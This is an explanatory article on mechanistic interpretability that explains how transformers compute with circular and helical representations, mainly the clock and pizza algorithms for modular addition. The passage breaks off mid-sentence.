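# How neural networks compute with representations shaped like circles, helices and other manifolds

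## Curved representations and the components that read them

A neural network represents information as lists of numbers called activations. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. When the information has ordered values, such as numbers, weekdays or positions in a text, the points for successive values often lie along a curve, which may be a circle, a helix or a more crumpled shape. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have found such curves in small networks trained on one arithmetic task and in large language models. After a curve is found, most of the computation still has to be explained, because later parts of the network take points on the curve as input and may rotate the curve, average points on it, fold it or compare it with another curve before the network produces an answer.

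### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back through another. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest, so layers can use different subspaces of it for different purposes. These subspaces don't have to line up with the coordinate axes. A circle in the residual stream can therefore lie in a plane at any angle to the axes, and researchers have to find that plane before they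 can see the circle.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position it may draw on, and it scores each pair by the dot product of query and key. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, fold the two learned matrices involved into one, the query-key matrix W_QK, so that the score between positions i and j is

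x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d,

where x_i and x_j are the residual-stream vectors (written as rows) and d is the size of the head. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds to position i a weighted sum of the vectors x_j, each multiplied by a second learned matrix, the output-value matrix. The two matrices do separate jobs: W_QK determines where the head draws from, and the output-value matrix determines what it copies.

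A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It often has thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries, called its pre-activation, and applies a nonlinear function to it. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A final matrix converts the neurons' values into a vector, which the layer adds to the stream. After the last layer, another linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible answer, and the model chooses the answer with the highest logit.

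Transformers also rescale each vector before a layer reads it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves this step out of its equations because, for any given input, the step is close to a linear map followed by multiplication by a single number.

### Circles, helices and other feature manifolds

A neural network can represent a quantity with many values as positions along a curve. Much interpretability research has instead assumed that a network stores a concept as a direction, with the concept more strongly present the further the vector extends along it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out that for a count from 1 to N, a single dimension is not expressive enough and N separate dimensions would be wasteful. A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise, and they found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku,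 a language model from Anthropic, when they studied how it tracks the number of characters since the last line break. The average residual-stream vectors for counts from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among them. The curve itself is one-dimensional, so a single number specifies a position on it.

A feature manifold is the curve or surface traced in activation space as a represented quantity takes all its values. Surfaces are rarer in the literature than curves, but *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere on which language models represent stars and constellations. The word "manifold" implies mathematical properties that no one has checked. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "partly convention" and partly hope, and in practice uses it to mean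 a curved, low-dimensional structure near which activations appear to lie.

The simplest closed curve is the circle. A circular embedding places the number a at the point (cos wa, sin wa) of a plane, with w = 2πk/p. The modulus p is the number of values before the count starts again, and the frequency k is the number of times the embedding goes round the circle as a runs through all p values. A 12-hour dial has p = 12 and k = 1, so each hour advances the angle by 30°. With k = 5, each hour advances it by 150°, and the hours still occupy twelve different places, but in the order 12, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1 and so on. With k = 2, the embedding goes round twice, so 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock land on the same point. Researchers tend to choose a prime p, for which such collisions cannot happen. Networks often hold several circles of different frequencies at once, so two numbers that are neighbours on one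 circle can be far apart on another.

The phase of a cosine pattern over the numbers on the circle is the angle at which the pattern peaks. The function cos(wa − φ) has phase φ, so it peaks at the number whose angle wa is φ. On an ordinary clock dial, with angles measured clockwise from 12, a pattern with a phase of 90° is highest at 3, zero at 12 and 6, and lowest at 9.

A helix adds a straight direction to one or more circles. With one circle, the number a maps to (cos wa, sin wa, ca) for some constant c. If the period is 12, 13 sits one turn above 1 on the helix instead of coinciding with it as on the dial. The curve that represents character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a helix in its first three dimensions and has a more complicated twist in the next three.

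One could describe any of these shapes as a collection of ordinary directions that happen to be active together, so counting a circle as one feature requires a definition. Chris Olah offered one in a note edited by Adam Jermyn for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The phrase "linear representation" had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and Olah keeps only the second. Linear behaviour means that features combine by addition and that a feature's intensity acts as scaling. A multidimensional feature is then a manifold in which every point lies on a ray from zero, and the whole manifold shrinks to zero as the intensity falls. Moving along a ray changes only how strongly the feature is present, so a change in meaning requires a change in angle.

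A circle centred on zero meets the definition, with the angle encoding the value and the radius encoding the intensity. A number stored only as a length along one direction does not meet it, because 4 would be indistinguishable from 2 at double strength. A helix does meet it. All its points are the same distance from its axis, so none is a scaled-up copy of another.

Bhalla and colleagues formalize the additive half of this picture by writing an activation as a sum of points, one from each of the few manifolds active at that moment. If every manifold is a single ray, their formula reduces to the older view that concepts are directions.

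Olah suggests continuity as evidence that a manifold is more than a set of co-occurring directions. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would favour a genuine curve. Checking between the weekdays matters because a researcher can always draw a smooth ring through seven points. When Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) did so in *Spokes, not a Ring*, they found seven separate states. Olah expressed little confidence that the definition would last, but it has been useful, mostly because it gives length and angle different meanings.

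### What a linear map can do to a circle

A linear map computes each output coordinate as a weighted sum of the input coordinates, with weights that stay the same whatever the input. It can rotate a circle, stretch it into an ellipse, flatten it into a line segment or carry it into another plane of the residual stream. For neurons the important case is projection onto a single direction. Write the two weights as r cos φ and r sin φ, which is possible for any pair of weights. The weighted sum for the point at angle θ is then

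r cos φ cos θ + r sin φ sin θ = r cos(θ − φ).

So a neuron that reads a circle has a shifted cosine as its pre-activation, and its weights set the phase. Trained networks come close to this ideal. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation for most of the 512 neurons in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 59.

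Rotating a circular representation can perform addition. On a clock face, a 90° turn moves every hour to the one three hours later, so a fixed rotation matrix can add three hours to any starting hour. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose query-key matrices do something similar. They rotate one curve that represents a count so that it lines up with another at a set offset.

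A linear map cannot double an angle. On a 12-hour dial, doubling sends the opposite points 3 and 9 both to 6, since 9 + 9 = 18, which is 6 on the dial. But opposite points are negatives of each other, and a linear map always sends negatives to negatives. Only zero is its own negative, so a linear map that sent both points of every opposite pair to the same place would have to send the entire circle to zero.

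Adding two angles that both vary is impossible for the same reason. On the dial 10 + 3 = 1. Replace both inputs with their opposites, 4 and 9, and the sum is 1 again, whereas the output of a linear map would have changed sign. Allowing the map to add a constant does not help, because the same argument then forces the output to be that constant for every input. The identity for the cosine of a sum shows what is missing:

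cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

In the formulas for adding the angles of two points on a circle, each term multiplies a coordinate of one point by a coordinate of the other. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that adding two embeddings as vectors is entirely linear, while adding their angles requires second-order interactions such as products.

To explain how a transformer computes on a circle, we have to identify where the nonlinearity enters. It can enter in only a few places. One is the nonlinear function inside the MLP. ReLU cuts off the lower half of a shifted cosine, and what remains is no longer a cosine of a single frequency. In newer models such as Meta's Llama 3, the neurons are gated, so each one multiplies two linear functions of the same vector after applying a nonlinear function to one of them. Attention is also nonlinear, because a head's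 score is a product of two vectors and the resulting weight multiplies whatever the head copies. If the attention weights never change, however, the head is linear. Yip and colleagues studied networks in which every attention weight is fixed at one half, so any operation on an angle beyond turning and averaging must happen in the ReLU layer.

### Decoding, use and operation

A claim about a curve in a network may be that an observer can decode a quantity from the activation, that the network uses that quantity, or that the network uses it through a particular operation. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence for another.

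The standard tool for decoding is a probe, a simple model trained to predict the quantity from the activation. A probe's success is only weak evidence about the shape of the representation. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for the character count that explained 98.5% of the variance, although the count does not lie along a line. A winding curve can still climb steadily in some direction. A successful probe also does not show that anything later in the network depends on the quantity.

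To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers intervene on it. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with one from another input, or with a fitted version, and see how the output changes. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the subspace that holds the character count, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they overwrote the count within six dimensions, the model's decision about breaking the line changed. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and have a causal bearing on it.

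How well a probe decodes information from an activation can be a poor guide to whether the network uses that information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which takes square tiles of an image as its tokens, to count black shapes. In the middle layers, probes on the tiles that contained shapes recovered the total count poorly. Yet replacing a shape's activation in a one-shape image with the same shape's activation from a two-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes on such tiles passed 90% accuracy, but swapping the activations did not change the answer. The weak decoding in the middle layers may be partly due to the probes, since a linear classifier misses information that is not laid out linearly. The late result is harder to explain away, because the answer no longer depended on the count in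 those tiles even though the probes could decode it.

Even a clean intervention does not show which operation the network performs. Suppose that moving a point from 3 to 4 on a circular representation raises a network's answer by one. The network could be adding angles or looking the answer up in a table. The shape can also suggest the wrong operation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges the months in a circle but works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 in base ten.

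Two networks can both represent numbers on a circle but compute with them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention. Both learned circular embeddings. By their account, the network with ordinary attention adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates (the clock algorithm), while the network with constant attention averages the two points and finds which pair of opposite slices of the disc the average lies in (the pizza algorithm).

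## Adding angles by multiplying coordinates: the clock algorithm

Researchers found the clock algorithm while studying grokking, which sometimes happens when a small network trains on a limited set of arithmetic problems. The network memorizes those problems early on, fails on others for thousands more passes through the data, and then quite suddenly starts to get those right too. To find out what changes inside the network, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned to add, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) had published a first account of the work in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, where Nanda reports having had no idea of the algorithm before reading it off the trained weights. The 2023 paper calls the algorithm Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues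 named it the "clock".

### The task and the three steps

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 possible pairs, and trained on 30% of them. The input is three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. This format does not indicate the order of the numbers, such as that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network produces its answer at the equals sign, so attention has to bring information about a and b to that position. The transformer had a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons.

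The algorithm starts by placing both numbers on a circle, a at (cos wa, sin wa) and b at (cos wb, sin wb), with w = 2πk/p as before. This step needs no computation, because the embedding matrix can store the two coordinates for each token.

Next, the network forms the point whose angle is the sum of the two angles. Its coordinates come from the angle-sum identities, the cosine formula given earlier and its counterpart for the sine:

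cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

The products make this the only step that a linear map can't perform.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer c by taking the dot product of the new point with c's own point on the circle:

cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants, so the network can store them as weights and this step is linear. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is exactly when c is the right answer.

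On the 12-hour dial with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1). The first coordinate of their sum is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second is −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of the number 1. Scoring the candidates gives 1 for the answer 1, 0.866 for its neighbours 12 and 2, zero for 4 and 10, and −1 for 7 on the opposite side. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12 from 13, since 390° and 30° are the same direction.

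### Why the network needs several circles

With one circle, the right answer gets the highest score, but by a small margin. For p = 59, the modulus that Zhong and colleagues used, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores cos(2π/59), a difference of about 0.006. If the network used these scores directly as logits, the right answer would be only 0.6% more probable than the nearest wrong one. Choosing another frequency does not widen the margin. Since p is prime, any frequency puts the same 59 evenly spaced points on the circle in a different order, so some wrong answer is always one step away from the right one.

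The frequency determines which wrong answers score highest. With k = 17, they are the answers that are off by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than two full rounds of 59. With k = 3 they are off by 20, and with k = 44 they are off by 4. When a network adds up the scores from several circles, the right answer therefore gets the maximum score from every circle, while a wrong answer that scores well on one circle usually scores badly on another. The frequencies 17, 3 and 44 come from Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network, but they illustrate the clock's readout equally well. With equal weights, the scores are as follows.

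| Candidate is off by | k = 17 | k = 3 | k = 44 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −0.24 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.86 |
| 7 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |

The highest-scoring of the 58 wrong answers is off by 20 and scores 1.94. Tripling the number of circles has increased the margin nearly 190-fold, from 0.006 to 1.06. A network with one circle could reach the same margin by multiplying all its scores by 190, but that would take large weights, and these networks are trained with weight decay, which penalizes them.

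The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For p = 113 and equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2.59. With a single circle, the margin would be less than 0.002.

How many circles does a network need as the modulus grows? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound for a network that adds cosines of m randomly chosen frequencies with equal weights. With modulus n, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

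m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The bound on the number of circles depends on the modulus n only through its logarithm. For a margin of a tenth of a point per circle (δ = 0.1) and at least an even chance of success, four circles are enough at n = 59, and twelve are enough at n = 1,000,000. The widest margin requires every frequency. At n = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, and using all of them gives the right answer a score of 29 and each wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5. The transformers that McCracken and colleagues trained learned far fewer frequencies than that, and the number they learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the bound would suggest.

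### Where the products come from

A one-layer transformer can form these products in its attention heads or its ReLU neurons. Attention is the more obvious place because a head already multiplies what it copies by its attention weights.

In this network, the token at the final position is always an equals sign, so each head's query there is constant, and the score the head gives to a number depends only on that number. Each head's scores therefore form a table with 113 entries, which Nanda and colleagues found follow a wave of a single frequency. The heads put almost no weight on the equals sign itself (0.1% to 0.4% on average), so the weights on a and b add up to nearly one, and the weight on a depends almost entirely on the difference between the two scores. Softmax makes this dependence an S-shaped curve, but a straight line fits it well, explaining 97.5% of the variance. When Nanda and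 colleagues replaced the curve with the line, the network's performance improved slightly.

Suppose, then, that a head's scores follow a plain cosine. For some constant m, its weight on a is ½ + m(cos wa − cos wb) and its weight on b is ½ − m(cos wa − cos wb). If the head copies the sine coordinate of each number, its output is

½(sin wa + sin wb) + m(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb).

Multiplying out the last two brackets gives sin wa cos wa + sin wb cos wb − (sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb). The final bracket is sin w(a+b), one of the two coordinates that the algorithm needs. The remaining terms each depend on a alone or b alone, and later weights would have to cancel them. The other coordinate, cos w(a+b), requires both cos wa cos wb and sin wa sin wb. If the same head copies cosines, it produces the first product but not the second, so one head can't compute both coordinates.

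Only two of the four heads in the trained network multiply in this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two both have attention patterns of frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so when one attends more to a, the other attends less to it by the same amount. Since they copy almost the same content, their products cancel, leaving a's content plus b's content at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these heads serve to boost the embeddings, which weight decay keeps small.

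Attention therefore supplies no products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the ReLU neurons have to do the multiplication. Zhong and colleagues describe attention's ability to multiply as crucial to the clock algorithm, but in the network where researchers first found the algorithm, attention does the multiplication for at most two of the five circles.

It is less obvious that ReLU can multiply. Nanda and Lieberum give an approximation that shows how a single neuron gets part of the way:

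ReLU(0.5 + cos wa + cos wb) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos wa + 0.695 cos wb + 0.43 cos wa cos wb

The neuron's input is a plain sum, but ReLU introduces a product term by cutting off the negative part. When both cosines are 1, the left side is 2.5 and the right side is about the same. Without the product term, the right side would be only 2.1. Nanda found this use of ReLU "very surprising". Nanda and Lieberum also trained a two-layer MLP, which has no attention, and it too learned to add by multiplying waves, using only its activation functions.

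### The evidence from one trained network

Much of the evidence depends on the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of 113 values as a constant plus cosine and sine waves of 56 frequencies. An embedding with no periodic structure would be spread across all 56 frequencies. The trained embedding has appreciable components at only six, and later parts of the network make significant use of five of these.

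The weights from the neurons to the logits are even sparser. Nanda and colleagues approximated this 113-by-512 matrix with ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The approximation error has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. They also measured how the activations along each direction vary with a and b. If the network runs the clock algorithm, the activations along the cosine direction for frequency 14 should be proportional to cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. The two largest terms they measured were 44.6 cos wa cos wb and −43.6 sin wa sin wb. For each of the ten directions, a multiple of cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

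This is strong evidence about what reaches the final step, since the method does not force the two coefficients to match. But a formula can capture most of the variance in an activation and still miss what the answer depends on, so the replacement experiments are stronger evidence. They measure the test loss, which is low when the network gives high probability to the right answers on pairs it did not train on. The intact network's test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

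- Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with a weighted sum of five cosines, cos w(a+b−c), one for each frequency. The loss fell to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.
- They removed everything from the logits except the five key frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%. Removing any one of the five made it much worse.
- They kept only the part of the neurons' activations that lies along the ten directions, and the loss halved. When they removed that part and kept the rest, it rose to 5.27, which is worse than guessing among the 113 answers at random (4.73).

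Deleting most of the network's output improves its performance, probably because some of the memorized solution remains in the deleted part and adds noise on new pairs.

The history of training supports this reading. Nanda and colleagues took copies of the network saved during training and measured how well each performed with only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training pairs without them. The network memorized the training pairs in about 1,400 passes through the data. From then until pass 9,400, it relied increasingly on the five frequencies, although its test loss barely changed. Test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized solution. The sudden improvement known as grokking therefore came after the network had gradually built the circuit responsible for it. Barez and colleagues still regard this as the most complete demonstration that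 measurements inside a network can track a capability before it shows in behaviour.

To check that their result was not specific to one network, Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on others. They retrained the network four times with different random starting weights, and each copy used three or four frequencies, which differed between copies. Two-layer transformers and networks with other prime moduli also had cosine-shaped logits. The sum of cosines fit some networks less well. It explained only 64% of the variance in the logits for a network trained on 80% of the pairs, and between 71% and 74% for three networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. Nanda and colleagues conclude that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some variation of the algorithm, though the variation may be large in cases like the network trained on 80%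 of the pairs. Some researchers now dispute that training produces true clocks.

### Multiplication as a relabelled clock

The same computation can also solve modular multiplication, which seems to have nothing to do with circles. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings to multiply numbers modulo 113 instead of adding them. Earlier studies had found that embeddings for modular multiplication used all frequencies, rather than the few used for addition, which suggested that networks multiply by a messier method.

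Nguyen argues that those studies had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of a single well-chosen number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Since 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, the exponents of 4 × 5 sum to 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7, the same remainder that 20 leaves. Modulo 113, the powers of 3 also include all 112 nonzero numbers, so multiplying these numbers is equivalent to adding their exponents modulo 112.

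Nguyen sorted the rows of the trained embedding by discrete logarithm and applied the Fourier transform again. In ordinary numerical order, the embedding's energy was spread almost evenly over the frequencies, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07 on a scale where 0 means perfectly even and 1 means fully concentrated. In the new order the coefficient was 0.58, and four frequencies stood out: 2, 8, 47 and 56. The number of neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency rose from 0 to 496, out of 512. Reordering could not make an unstructured embedding look this orderly, so the periodicity must already have been there. Nguyen found the same sparsity for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of training runs with different random seeds at p = 113.

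Of the four frequencies, only 47 gives a circle of 112 separate points. The other three share factors with 112, so some exponents land on the same point. Frequency 2 has 56 distinct points and frequency 8 has 14. At frequency 56, each step in the exponent is half a turn, which leaves one point for even exponents and one for odd, so adding angles there only shows whether the sum is even or odd. The network again depends on the sum over frequencies to single out one answer.

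The evidence that this network uses the clock algorithm is weaker than the evidence for addition. Nguyen analyzed spectra and activation patterns but reported no replacement experiments like those of Nanda and colleagues. The results do show that a researcher can miss a circular representation by assuming that the values are arranged around the circle in their usual order.

### The step inside the MLP

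Both studies leave the middle of the computation unexplained. Nanda and colleagues showed what enters the MLP (waves in a and b, with a few products from attention) and what the final weights read from it (cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b)). They then fitted formulas to the outputs of the neurons in between. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing only waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained over 85% of the variance, and replacing the neurons with the formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These formulas describe each neuron's output, but don't explain how several hundred truncated waves, each with its own phase, add up to the two coordinates while everything else cancels. Nanda and Lieberum called the details of the multiplication "highly convoluted". Yip and colleagues later described the MLP in this account as a black box that can be checked only by running it on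 every possible input.

The gap matters because there are ways to compute cos w(a+b) without the angle-sum identities. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting the attention heads raises the loss to 24.3, but this can't show that the network needs attention to multiply, because without the heads no information about a or b reaches the equals sign. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network is a more specific test, because its heads copy both numbers but can't multiply them. It still learned to add, by averaging the two points.

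## Averaging two points and folding the result: the pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues call their constant-attention network (the pizza) Model A and their ordinary transformer (the clock) Model B. One sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section has the labels reversed.

### Two networks that differ only in attention

Both models are the same size as the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Each takes just two tokens, a and b, as input and outputs its answer at the position of b. Both were trained on a random 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs.

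In Model A, every attention weight is fixed at one, so the query-key matrices have no effect and each head simply adds up what it copies from the two positions. If x_a and x_b are the two embeddings and M is the combined effect of the four heads' output-value matrices, the MLP receives

x_b + M(x_a + x_b).

The first term is the vector that was in the residual stream at b's position. Without it, Model A would be a plain MLP applied to the sum of two embeddings. The term seems to matter little, because Model A's logits respond almost identically to small changes in either embedding. This similarity is hard to reconcile with the clock algorithm, where the effect of changing a's coordinates depends on b's coordinates and the logits usually respond differently to the two embeddings, as they do in Model B.

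### From the average to the answer

Adding two points and averaging them differ only by a factor of two, so Zhong and colleagues describe the algorithm in terms of the average. Its coordinates follow from two standard identities:

(cos wa + cos wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

The average is therefore the point at angle w(a+b)/2 on the circle, multiplied by cos(w(a−b)/2). The sum of the two numbers sets the angle of that point, and their difference sets the average's distance from the centre. When the cosine is negative, the average lies on the opposite side of the centre from that point.

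On the 12-hour dial, six pairs of different numbers add up to 1. The averages of 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie at 15°, at distances of 0.966, 0.707 and 0.259 from the centre. The averages of 9 and 4, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6 lie at 195°, at distances of 0.259, 0.707 and 0.966. All six points are on one line through the centre. Each of the twelve possible answers has its own line, 15° from the next, and the region closest to a given line consists of two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the algorithm its name. (Opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 average to the centre itself, which is on every line.)

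To find the answer, the network has to identify which line the average is on, regardless of which end it is at. A linear map gives the two ends opposite outputs. Taking the absolute value makes these outputs equal by folding the number line at zero, so that −3 lands on 3.

The most direct method would be to measure how far the average extends along each answer's line. The score for candidate c would be the absolute value of the dot product of the average with (cos(wc/2), sin(wc/2)). This equals |cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b−c)/2)|, which is largest for the right answer. Zhong and colleagues report that trained networks don't commonly do this. It would require a separate absolute value for each of the 59 candidates, and the right answer's score would exceed the next highest by only about a quarter as much as with the method they found.

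That method uses a few folds to build a new point at twice the angle of the average. Doubling removes the ambiguity because 15° and 195° double to 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. Suppose that the average is (x, y), with length r and angle t. Then

|x| − |y| = r(|cos t| − |sin t|) ≈ r cos 2t.

The function |cos t| − |sin t| closely approximates cos 2t. The two are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than 0.17, and cos 2t accounts for 99% of the variance in |cos t| − |sin t|. Since 2t differs from w(a+b) only by whole turns, |x| − |y| is close to r cos w(a+b), the first coordinate of the new point.

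The second coordinate comes from the same fold along axes turned by 45°:

(|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2 ≈ r sin 2t.

The readout is the same as the clock's, and since r is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, the logit for candidate c is approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c).

The clock's logit is the second factor alone.

For 10 + 3 on the dial, the two points are (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.25, 0.067), which has length 0.259 and angle 15°. The first fold gives 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, and the second gives (0.317 − 0.183)/√2 = 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at about 27°. Exact doubling would have given 30°, the angle of 1, which is still the nearest number on the dial. The scores are 0.206 for the answer 1, 0.183 for 12 and 0.174 for 2. The right answer scores highest, but by a much smaller margin than in the clock algorithm, where the top two scores are 1 and 0.866.

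ReLU neurons can compute these absolute values exactly, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Each absolute value takes two neurons, so each circle takes eight. Trained networks use many more neurons, which fold at many different angles.

### Why the logits depend on the difference

The right answer to a sum does not depend on how far apart the two numbers are, so the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| looks like a defect. Zhong and colleagues prove a short lemma that explains where it comes from. Write α for wa and β for wb. Any linear combination of cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β that stays the same when α and β are swapped has the form

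cos((α−β)/2) g(α+β)

for some function g. The proof takes two steps. The symmetry forces the two cosines to have the same coefficient, and likewise the two sines, so the combination is m(cos α + cos β) + n(sin α + sin β) for some m and n. The identities for the average then take the factor cos((α−β)/2) out of both brackets.

In Model A, a neuron that reads a single circle has a pre-activation of this form, apart from any constant the neuron adds. ReLU preserves the size of the factor, because ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) for any positive number s, and only the factor's sign affects what the neuron does with g. The output of every neuron on that circle is therefore proportional to |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, and so is any weighted sum of those outputs. The lemma applies to the inputs to the neurons, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a network that is symmetric overall can still contain parts that are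 not. But since the factor does not depend on how a network folds, they treat the pattern it leaves in the logits as the defining feature of the pizza algorithm.

With a different nonlinearity, the factor takes another form. If the neurons squared their inputs, the fold would be x² − y², which is exactly r² cos 2t, so the angle would double without error and the factor would be cos²(w(a−b)/2). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, find this squared factor when they work out the contribution of a single squaring neuron. The squared version also shows how close folding is to multiplying:

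cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos w(a+b) = ½ cos w(a+b) + ¼ cos 2wa + ¼ cos 2wb.

The first term on the right is half of the clock's coordinate. The other two each depend on only one of the numbers. Squaring a sum produces the product of its two parts, so the network gets the products that the clock uses, plus some extra terms.

He and colleagues also have experimental evidence that folding is the operation that matters. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on the sum of two embeddings, with a modulus of 23, and then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. With the absolute value or the square, the network still got every answer right. With the identity function or the cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers. The identity was bound to fail because it makes the whole network linear. The cube's failure is more informative because the cube is nonlinear,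 but it gives z and −z opposite outputs and so can't bring the two ends of a line together. The test shows what the learned weights rely on, but not what a network trained with the cube from the start would have learned.

The lemma depends on symmetry, and a network without attention need not be symmetric. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a single ReLU layer can add correctly when each neuron's phase for a is unrelated to its phase for b. In that construction, a neuron's pre-activation is cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), and its weight for candidate c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Averaging the neurons' contributions over all pairs of phases gives a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), with no factor that depends on a − b. A ReLU layer can therefore produce the clock's logits without attention.

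Some trained networks come close to this. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, have neurons that respond about equally strongly whatever the distance between a and b. According to a theorem in the same paper, a group's pre-activations depend only on the two coordinates of the vector sum if each neuron in the group reads both numbers at the same phase, but on all four coordinates of the two points if the phases are unrelated. The pizza algorithm's extra factor therefore comes from adding the embeddings before the nonlinearity, as constant attention does.

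### Evidence from the logits

For the right answer, c = a + b, the term cos w(a+b−c) equals 1, so each circle contributes |cos(w(a−b)/2)| to the right answer's logit under the pizza formula and a constant under the clock formula. Zhong and colleagues arranged the right answers' logits in a grid with a row for each value of a − b and a column for each value of a + b. In Model A, the logits are roughly the same along each row and differ between rows, whereas Model B's grid has no such pattern. If the three frequencies that Model A relies on (17, 3 and 44) had equal weights, the pizza formula would give the right answer a logit of 3 when a = b and only 1.09 when the numbers are ten apart.

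The grid mixes the patterns of three circles, so Zhong and colleagues also examined each circle separately. They found the plane of each circle among the principal components of the embeddings, the directions along which the 59 vectors vary most. They then removed everything outside that plane from the embeddings and ran the rest of the network unchanged. With a single circle left, Model A's accuracy falls to zero at certain values of a − b, while Model B's accuracy does not depend on a − b.

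They then compared all 205,379 of Model A's logits, for every pair and every candidate answer, with the two formulas:

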